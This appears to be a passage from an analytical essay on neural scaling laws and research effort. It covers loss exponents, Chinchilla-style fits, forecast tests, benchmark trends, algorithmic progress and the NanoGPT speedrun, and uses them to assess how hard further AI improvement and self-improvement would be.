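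On TinyStories, doubling the distance a model can look back requires about 3.4 times as much text and removes only 20% of the excess. Halving the excess requires looking back more than eight times as far.

The predictions fit the observed exponents well, without any adjustment to match them. On TinyStories, though, the observed exponent falls as the fit includes larger amounts of text, until its range barely overlaps with the predicted one. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail once the usable distance approaches the model's maximum context length, which may explain the decline.

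The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach well, so that its predictions are limited mainly by how far back it can look. On TinyStories, the error from using those tokens imperfectly did fall faster than the predicted overall rate, for distances of up to 12 tokens. But the largest training sets allowed models to look back only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. The estimate of γ for WikiText is also uncertain, because it comes from a fit to three points.

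The fits for γ and for the observed exponent also assume that the loss has no floor and can fall to zero. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent seem less than half its true size. When they trained small two-layer models on web text and included a floor in the fit, the exponent for data was about 0.51, so each halving of the loss above the floor took only about four times as much text. The two studies used different text and different models, so the floor may explain only part of the gap between the exponents. The floor in the 0.51 fit was also the lowest loss that a model of a given size could reach, and a larger model might do better. As with the weather service, a floor set too high makes improvement look easier than it is, so 0.51 may be too large. The agreement between the predicted and observed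 exponents is therefore good evidence that the structure of text affects how fast models learn, but weaker evidence that halving the loss takes 43 or 137 times as much data.

### Rare facts and random walks

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives slow learning from how often words occur. Zipf's law is the observation that a few words are very common and a great many are rare, with frequency falling as a power of a word's rank. As a text gets longer, new words therefore keep appearing, but at a falling rate. The number of different words in a text of t tokens grows roughly as t^β, where β is less than 1. (This β is not the one that measures correlations.)

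Dębowski links words to prediction using an idealised text in which each token is a statement about one of infinitely many facts. The writer mentions popular facts often and obscure ones rarely, and never contradicts an earlier statement. A reader can predict a fact every time it comes up except the first. After t statements, the share that concern new facts has fallen to about t^(−(1−β)), and the excess error falls at the same rate.

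Tests with text-compression programs put β at about 0.8, assuming that information in real text grows at the same rate as new facts in the idealised text. The exponent for data is then at most 0.2, and each halving takes at least 32 times the text. This limit would hold for any network design, because it comes from facts that haven't yet appeared in the training text. But it concerns performance on the hardest future passages, and the step from words to information relies on the idealised text. Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary widely between studies. The exponent of 0.51 is well above the limit, so either the limit doesn't apply to those experiments or the fitted floor was too high.

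Loss can follow a power law even when the data contain no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The walker chose a link at random at each point, so the walks contained no rare facts or long-range correlations. The loss of small language models trained on these walks still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 0.75 for dataset size. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve.

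One can also learn such a walk by counting how often each step follows each point. The excess error of this method falls as 1/n, as expected with a fixed number of unknowns, so each halving takes twice the data. The language models needed about 2.5 times as much data for each halving, so at least part of the difficulty of improving them came from the method of learning rather than from the data.

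The structure of the data still affected the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for model size was about 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the previous one, but about 0.5 on real text. So power laws in text may help determine how fast models improve, even though the loss can follow a power law without them.

### Choosing the data and changing the method

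Most of these results assume that a learner takes whatever examples come along. Suppose a laboratory wants to predict whether a new alloy will be solid or liquid at any given temperature, and each test shows whether it has melted at one temperature. If the laboratory picks temperatures at random, it must roughly double the total number of tests to halve the range in which the melting point could lie. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each halving takes just one more test. Twenty of these tests narrow the range to a millionth of its original width, which would take around two million random tests.

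A similar approach can work for choosing training data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher and others showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that careful selection of data can make error fall faster than a power law. If the laboratory could only choose from tests that other people had already run at random temperatures, however, it would need about twice as many to choose from for each halving. Selection would save it from studying most of the tests, but somebody would still have had to run them. Unreliable tests would also reduce the advantage, because the laboratory would have to repeat them.

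The predictor's design can also change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents than the deep ones they tested, because shallow networks cannot learn even simple artificial grammars. On some artificial data with a nested structure, convolutional networks did better than transformers, the design behind most language models. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position, so it doesn't have to relearn a pattern for each new position. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage carries over to predicting the next token in real text.

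Barkeshli and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the exponent for model size can be improved on real text. It rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5 when they changed how a network's starting weights and learning rates depend on its width. If the new exponent is right, halving the excess would take a model four times as large instead of seven times. But the two sets of runs also used different batch sizes and let the models take in different amounts of text at once, so the new settings may not explain the whole gain. A confirmed change in the exponent would be important because the refinements Forethought described did not change it.

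Theorems can show what the best method achieves under given assumptions, but not how long it will take someone to find better assumptions. With 100 facts about each driver, the insurer needs 67 million times the data for each halving. If it discovers that only four of them matter, it needs only four times as much. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four facts out of 100, and a computer could try them all. But the useful facts may be combinations that nobody has thought of, such as how often a person drives at night on unfamiliar roads. There is no complete list of those to search, so how soon someone thinks of them depends on the designer's skill.

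## Training runs: how error falls with compute and data

Learning theory gives a different exponent for each set of assumptions about the data, and nobody knows in advance which assumptions fit real text. Developers therefore measure the exponent by training many small models, varying the model size or the amount of text, and fitting a curve to the losses. Then they train a much larger model and check how well the curve predicted its loss.

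### From small runs to a formula

A scaling experiment starts with a fixed recipe, which covers the network's design, the mixture of text and the rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation). With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a team could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on about 4 billion tokens. The loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a very small model can't make full use of its text and a very large one gets too little text to learn from. The team finds that size by training models of several sizes at each compute budget.

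Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set of these fits in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Zhao and Ren report in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute in Kaplan's work and as the 0.50 power in Hoffmann's. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann would increase both tenfold.

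*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes Kaplan's result to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged, which favoured large models trained for few steps. Zhao and Ren cite later experiments in which learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and ways of counting compute explained most of the gap.

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

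The 1.69 is the floor, the second term is the excess from the model's limited size, and the third is the excess from limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, an earlier model, was 40 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on 2.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives an excess of 0.10 from size and 0.14 from data, for a total loss of 1.93.

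When compute is divided well between model size and data, the ratio of the two terms stays constant as the budget grows, so halving the excess means halving both. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times the parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the data term takes 11.9 times the text (2^(1/0.28)). Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it must rise about 90-fold. The 40-billion-parameter model would grow to about 300 billion parameters, trained on about 29 trillion tokens, and the total loss would fall by only 6%, from 1.93 to 1.81.

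Increasing only one resource is much less efficient. If the model stayed at 40 billion parameters, the first halving would take more than a thousand times the text, and a second halving would be impossible because the size term alone exceeds a quarter of the original excess.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the formula to 240 of Hoffmann's more than 400 data points. Their exponent for model size was close to Hoffmann's, but the one for data was clearly higher. (The title refers to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their conclusions.)

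| | Hoffmann | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Parameters needed to halve the excess | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Text needed | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Compute needed | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The standard errors on the re-fitted exponents are about 0.02. If both exponents were off by that much in the same direction, each halving would take about 40 or about 60 times as much compute, depending on the direction. The re-fit also has a different floor, so the quantity being halved isn't exactly the same in the two columns.

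The advice about dividing compute seems more robust than the individual constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the advice after the criticism and found that it held up. However, the best division depends on the training text. For Gopher's compute budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contrasts the 40 billion parameters from Hoffmann's formula with 73 billion from Hoffmann's own runs on C4, another collection of web text.

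Dividing compute better between parameters and data also reduced error considerably. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on about one or two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. By Hoffmann's formula, training with Gopher's compute at one token per parameter leaves an excess of 0.30, instead of 0.24 with a better division. With that division, a run would reach 0.30 using about a quarter of the compute.

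### Tests on larger runs

The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, ran one of the strictest recent tests of whether small training runs can predict the loss of a larger one. It trained its Delphi suite of models with the same recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Before the largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast based on much smaller models. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, the forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

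Most of the loss is a floor that more compute and data can't reduce, so an error of 0.2% in the total is a larger percentage of the excess above that floor. Hoffmann's formula gives a model of that size a loss of about 2.02, of which 0.33 is excess. If Delphi's proportions are similar, its forecast missed the excess by about 1%, which is still very accurate.

The success depended partly on how the team fitted its curve. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods by fitting them to Delphi's smaller runs and predicting the seven largest. The team's own forecast had a mean error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for a standard fit of Hoffmann's formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula has a similar weakness on Hoffmann's original data. It describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse as the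 compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

Scaling laws can also work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted one to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit, and all five losses were within 1% of the prediction.

But an accurate forecast doesn't establish the exponent, because quite different formulas can fit the same runs. The two curves below stay within 0.01 of each other as compute grows from 1 to 100 units.

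| Compute | Floor 1.7, exponent 0.15 | Floor 1.5, exponent 0.117 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30,000 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess | 102 times | 380 times |

At 30,000 units of compute, 300 times beyond the data, the two curves' predicted losses differ by only 0.05. But reaching the second curve's loss at that point would take 6.6 times as much compute on the first curve, and the two curves imply very different levels of difficulty for each halving.

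In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found this problem in four real sets of training runs, including Delphi and Hoffmann's. For each set, they started with a curve fitted by a standard procedure and searched for others that matched the runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

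Some of that spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in an artificial example where Mlodozeniec and Frei could guarantee that two curves were both within 1% of the best fit, the curves still disagreed by a factor of 75. The small standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty about whether the figure is 50 or 90 times per halving.

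Another common method estimates the best model size at each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses and taking its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this method is biased even on artificial data without noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimated that the bias amounted to 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. That is small compared with the uncertainty in extrapolating hundreds of times beyond the data.

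### Departures from a single power law

If loss has a floor, a log-log graph of total loss against compute must bend. Kaplan's formula had no floor, and Forethought used his team's runs to derive its figure of a million times the compute to halve the loss. Hoffmann's formula has the same slope as Kaplan's at a loss of about 2.5, so the two can describe the same small models. Because Hoffmann's formula has a floor, though, cutting the total loss by 1% takes about 23% more compute at a loss of 2.5 and about 70% more at 1.93.

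The excess loss can also depart from a power law because text is a mixture of kinds that may improve at different rates. Suppose half the excess comes from computer code and shrinks with an exponent of 0.3, while the other half comes from legal documents and shrinks with an exponent of 0.1. The first halving of the combined excess takes 46 times the compute, the second takes another 117 times and the third about another 340 times. As the excess from code nears zero, legal text makes up almost all of the remainder, and the compute multiplier per halving approaches 1,024. So prediction can get harder to improve even when difficulty is measured by this multiplier, which stays constant under a single power law.

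Zhao and Ren derive bends of this kind mathematically and write that real learning curves at finite model sizes "systematically bend away from a single power law". In their analysis, error levels off early on the types of text that models learn quickly, and the slowest type determines how fast large models improve. They also show that the best division between model size and data can shift as budgets grow.

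Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that average loss, despite its clean trends, combines groups of text that may improve at different rates. They trained 255 models to track how the gaps between such groups changed as compute increased.

The Delphi forecast suggests that any bend in the curve was gentle over a 300-fold range, at least for its training recipe and text. The two curves in the table above show that a slow change in the exponent could easily go unnoticed over that range.

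### When the text runs out

By Hoffmann's formula, each halving of the excess error takes about 12 times as much text. If the supply of text stays at 2.4 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model can only cut the excess from 0.24 to 0.14. Training on the same text several times can help, but only up to a point.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train models when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. With existing methods, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made models overfit: they learned accidental features of the training text and got worse on new text. The researchers found that the best setting for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as a power law in the number of parameters, towards a floor set by the available text.

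So the upward bend in these runs came from the training recipe and disappeared when Kim and colleagues changed it. Error still had a floor set by the available text, which developers might lower with a method that helps models learn more from each token. Formulas for predicting error also have to account for repeated text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes one with a term for overfitting and fits it to five published sets of language-model runs, including one in which models read the same text many times.

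We can only guess how soon this will matter at the largest scale. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, predicts that a leading model in 2028 will use about 15 times the training compute of the largest 2026 models and need 4.5 times more text than will be available. Its author expects the shortage to cancel part of the gain, but is unsure how much.

### Models that forecast time series

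Some developers train large models on numerical series, such as electricity use or road traffic, and then use them to forecast series they haven't seen. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 21 of these models on 23 forecasting tasks. They divided each model's average error by that of a simple rule that repeats the value from the previous season. Their fitted law for this ratio, R, is

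ln R = 0.966 + 0.043·ln H − 0.362·ln L − 0.0018·ln N·ln L + 0.0222·(ln L)²

H is the number of steps to forecast, L is the number of past steps the model takes as input, and N is its number of parameters, in millions.

With 4,096 past steps, doubling the model's size reduces error by only about 1%. A longer history also soon stops helping. For a model with 22 million parameters, increasing the history from 1,024 past steps to 2,048 cuts error by 3%, and increasing it to 4,096 cuts error by another 1%. At 8,192 steps, error rises slightly. Gains stop at about 3,900 steps for this model and 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion parameters, so larger models can use somewhat more of the past.

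To test the law, Dai and colleagues refitted it to 16 models and used it to predict the results of the five they had left out. Those five, the Toto 2.0 family, share one design and range from about 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. When averaged over five forecast horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 past steps and 1.5% with 4,096. For individual combinations of size, history and horizon, they were off by an average of 11.5%. According to the law, the largest Toto model should have only about 9% less error than the smallest, despite being roughly 600 times as large. The test therefore supports the average trend with size, but the law predicts individual results poorly.

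The law doesn't include a floor, the error that no model can remove, so a 1% cut in total error could still be a large cut in the error above that floor. The models also differ in training data and design, so this isn't a controlled experiment like Delphi.

### What a lower loss is worth

*Leon Lang's Shortform* points out that people use "scaling breaks down" for several claims. They may mean that the excess loss no longer follows a straight line, that the loss still falls but task performance doesn't improve, or that task performance improves too slowly to be worth the money.

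A small percentage drop in loss can be a large improvement in prediction, so Hoffmann's formula supports the pessimists less than it seems to. In the formula, 90 times the compute lowers the total loss by only 0.12, or 6%. But loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all tokens, so this drop makes the correct next token about 13% more probable in the typical case. These gains multiply across tokens, making a 100-token passage more than 100,000 times as probable.

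The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that the last improvements in predicting text require the deepest understanding. A model can first learn which letters and words are common, and then learn grammar. The remaining improvements come in places where a good guess depends on facts, arithmetic or what a person is thinking. Because these places are rare, a model can learn a great deal about them while its average loss barely falls.

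Suppose a recipe for four people needs 300 grams of flour, and the text later gives the amount for six. Most of the surrounding words are easy to predict, but predicting 450 takes a little arithmetic. If a model raises the probability it assigns to 450 from 10% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by 2.2. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this reduces the average loss by 0.0022.

The argument shows that small reductions in loss can reflect large gains in understanding, but not that they usually do. Rare facts also contribute to the remaining loss, as in Dębowski's account of slow learning. A model can therefore lower its loss by memorising the names of obscure footballers, which won't help it with arithmetic.

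*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some indirect support for looking beyond average loss. It argues that averaging the losses on individual tokens hides useful information, and it forecasts task performance more accurately by giving a neural network the individual losses. Two models with the same average loss may therefore have learned different things. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also cites several studies in which lower loss did not reliably lead to better performance.

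### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually scored by the share a model gets right. Scores can stay flat while predictions improve. On the benchmarks that Marin's team used, Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs performed close to chance, even though the probabilities they gave to correct answers were rising smoothly.

Benchmark scores are much harder to forecast than loss. Delphi's largest model solved 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a standard curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs missed that score by 13 percentage points. They got within 3 points by also testing the small models with help from a stronger model that could see the solution. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, which shows a trend that is hard to see in their unaided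 scores.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. This score followed an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs it was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

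If a sigmoid runs from 0 to 100%, the odds of a correct answer are a power of compute:

p/(1 − p) = k·C^b

where p is the share of correct answers, and k and b are constants. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds. A model that starts at 50% then goes to 75%, 90% and 96.4%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 and then to 6.4, but the number of wrong answers falls by a larger factor each time, and that factor approaches three. A score can therefore level off while each halving of the errors gets no more expensive.

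The sigmoids that Zhang and colleagues fitted could also level off below 100%, which would be a real limit for the models they studied. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve fitted to earlier models at the same training compute, so any ceiling in that curve was temporary.

The choice of score can also change how much compute an improvement is estimated to take. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) had models from the open Pythia family attempt each GSM8K problem many times. They fitted the negative logarithm of the success rate with a power law in compute plus a floor. With one attempt per problem, the exponent was about 0.12, so halving the gap above the floor took about 300 times the compute.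 When one success in 10,000 attempts was enough, the exponent was about 0.375, and halving the gap took about 6 times the compute.

The floor also changed. With one attempt it was about 2, which implies that the Pythia models could never solve more than about 14% of the problems, however much compute they had. Delphi's largest model solved 25.9%. The test conditions differed, but the comparison suggests that the 14% limit came from the Pythia recipe and doesn't apply to language models in general.

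### The claim of a scaling wall

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argued that larger language models were approaching an intrinsic limit. Shukla drew a sigmoid curve of MMLU-Pro scores against training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOPs and 95%, which Shukla described as close to the ceiling, at 5.6 times that amount. Around the 90% point, the curve's slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the slope then falls by a factor of 3.6 with every further tenfold increase.

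Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the number of wrong answers. By Shukla's figures, this takes 5.6 times the compute, far less than the 50 or 90 times needed to halve the excess loss. The gain in percentage points has to shrink near the top because no score can pass 100%. If wrong answers fall from 10% to 2.8% and then to 0.8%, each step reduces them by the same factor of 3.6, but accuracy rises by 7.2 points and then by 2.

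The stated ceiling doesn't fit the stated rates either. If the gain per tenfold increase fell by a factor of 3.6 each time, further increases would eventually raise the score from 95% to nearly 99%.

The evidence for the curve is also weak. Shukla anchored it to only two models, from different companies. The paper treats Hoffmann's 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but it is the exponent for model size. In Hoffmann's formula, the exponent for compute is about 0.15 when the compute is divided well between model size and training data.

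Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results support part of Shukla's claim. On MMLU-Pro, the best attainable score for a given amount of training compute changed little between generations of models, so getting a higher score mostly required more compute. But on difficult mathematics, attainable scores kept rising without more training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a single limit on language models as a whole.

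### Longer tasks

Another measure of progress, which has no upper limit, is the length of the tasks a model can complete. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon grew roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and one shared exponent explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, perhaps partly because Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little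 text for its size. Adjusting for this with Hoffmann's formula raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

The length of the tasks a system can complete can keep growing while its accuracy per step approaches 100%, like the time between failures in Ord's example. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a system completes 69-step tasks half the time. Halving that chance to 0.5% raises accuracy per step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of the tasks the system completes half the time, to 138 steps.

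Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, and note that OpenAI's research compute grew at almost the same rate as the time horizon. If training compute grew at that rate too, then under their model, doubling the time horizon with fixed methods takes roughly four times the compute. That is far less than the 50 or 90 times needed to halve the excess loss.

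The evidence for a power law is weaker for task length than for loss, though. It comes from only two model families, and the team inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the rest less carefully than usual. Even if each doubling of task length takes the same proportional increase in compute, progress could slow if compute grows more slowly. Using OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. They assume that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve.

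### Methods held fixed

Controlled training runs isolate the effect of compute and data by keeping the recipe the same. They can show how much a hundred times the compute would reduce error with that recipe, but not how hard it would be to find a better one.

A better training method can lower the whole error curve. Whitfill and colleagues compared two families that used different training methods but had similar slopes. This fits Forethought's observation that refinements have mostly lowered the constant without changing the exponent. But two families are too few to rule out a method that changes the slope.

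These loss curves don't show improvements made after the main training run, when developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Zhang and colleagues found that this post-training added little on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, where the original models were already close to the best attainable scores. On difficult mathematics and instruction-following, the original models scored well below post-trained models with the same pre-training compute. The curves also don't show how much research it took to find the post-training methods.

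## Research records: how much effort each improvement takes

Much of the effort behind a better-designed predictor is research. To measure how much research each improvement takes, we need records of how much training methods have improved and how much work went into improving them. Both records are patchy, and AI developers keep much of the record of work private.

### How fast methods improve

Progress in training methods is usually called algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed loss or benchmark score. If a score took 9 units of compute with 2023 methods and 1 unit with 2025 methods, efficiency tripled each year on average.

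*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. When a developer trains several models with the same recipe, their scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope of that line converts a gain in score into an equivalent increase in compute. The scores of leading models rose by about 0.297 a year more than expected from their extra compute. With an average slope of 0.168, a year of better methods raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

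That slope came from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The steepest of the three slopes implies progress by a factor of about 4 a year, and the shallowest implies about 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

An older, widely used estimate, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024, is about 3 times a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and excludes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and covers models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached their level of capability with the least compute, and estimates 16 to 60 times a year. This is "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and matching a capability is probably easier than reaching it first. Developers may also have tuned later models to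 the benchmarks, which would inflate the figure. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who discussed the post with its author, agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

The rate of improvement also depends on the size of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the progress may have come from better training data, which in Benthall's terms would be improvement through data.

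Methods that reach the same loss with less compute let developers remove more of the excess loss with the same computers, though they do not lower the floor. By Hoffmann's formula, halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, those gains alone would halve the excess in about four years.

### Progress compared with effort

Economists often relate progress to research effort with an equation of this form:

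Ȧ/A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is efficiency, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

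With constant effort, growth slows whenever β is above 0. If AI systems do the research and effort grows in step with efficiency, replacing S with A gives a growth rate of θ·A^(λ−β), which rises only if λ/β is greater than 1. Tadepalli stated this condition in terms of doublings.

Suppose efficiency initially doubles in a year and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2, and efficiency grows a thousandfold in 7.2 years, by which time its percentage growth rate has doubled. If λ is 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, the same gain takes 14.4 years, and the growth rate has halved by the end. At a ratio of exactly 1, the gain takes 10 years. Even at 0.8, efficiency rises by more each year than the year before, as in the earlier model with recalcitrance I^0.1, so progress doesn't necessarily stall below the threshold. At 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 14.4 years, which no real system can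 reach, so the ratio would have to fall at some point.

The ratio λ/β is easiest to estimate while progress is steady, because growth in effort then exactly offsets the rising difficulty. The ratio therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort (both as logarithms). Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency tripled each year. Staff at leading laboratories and the compute available for experiments also roughly tripled, so their estimate of the ratio is 1, which is the threshold.

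Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different ratios for the same growth in effort.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 1.0 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.6 |

The figure for effort is also uncertain, because laboratories don't publish how they divide research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI assistants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the true ratio is lower than the one in the table.

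### Do good ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks improvements get harder to find as research progresses, and that this is a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

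Thorstad's example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 chip makers needed about 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep up that pace.

These figures are good evidence that β is above 0, but not that λ/β is below 1. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so λ/β is about 5. If research effort had grown in step with the power of the chips, progress would have sped up enormously, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

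It didn't, because chips could do little of the research. The ratio of 5 also depends on measuring improvement by transistor count. If we thought a chip with 32 times the transistors was only twice as good, the ratio would be about 1. This is the same problem with units as before. For AI research, the useful unit is probably how much research the improved system can do.

Thorstad grants that AIs doing research could cope better with the large body of existing knowledge, which slows human researchers down. But he calls fishing-out, the depletion of easier ideas, "a feature of problems, not agents", which implies that AIs would face it too. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That seems right, but research capacity can compound over the same rounds, so the outcome still depends on the ratio between the two.

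### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, provides a more direct record of effort. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything about the training method, but not the chips or the target. METR (2026) traced 77 successive records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give dates for some of the steps in between.

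| Date | Training time (minutes) | Months since previous row | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | | |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | 5 | 6 |
| November 2024 | 7.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| January 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 14 | 13 |

The last halving took far longer than the others in calendar time. But the record time barely changed in the first half of 2025, according to a forum post quoted in metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*, and we can't tell from the dates whether contestants were stuck or busy with something else.

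METR (2026) estimated the hours of work behind each record by interviewing two of the most active contestants and having an AI model judge the effort behind every change to the code. Until about January 2025, each 1% cut in training time cost roughly $200 in labour. After that, it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

Much of this apparent twelvefold rise in effort per improvement may be an artefact. Most of the early records borrowed techniques from published papers and software, and the estimate leaves out the hours other people spent inventing them. METR found that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one, so the measured effort may have risen because contestants ran out of techniques to borrow.

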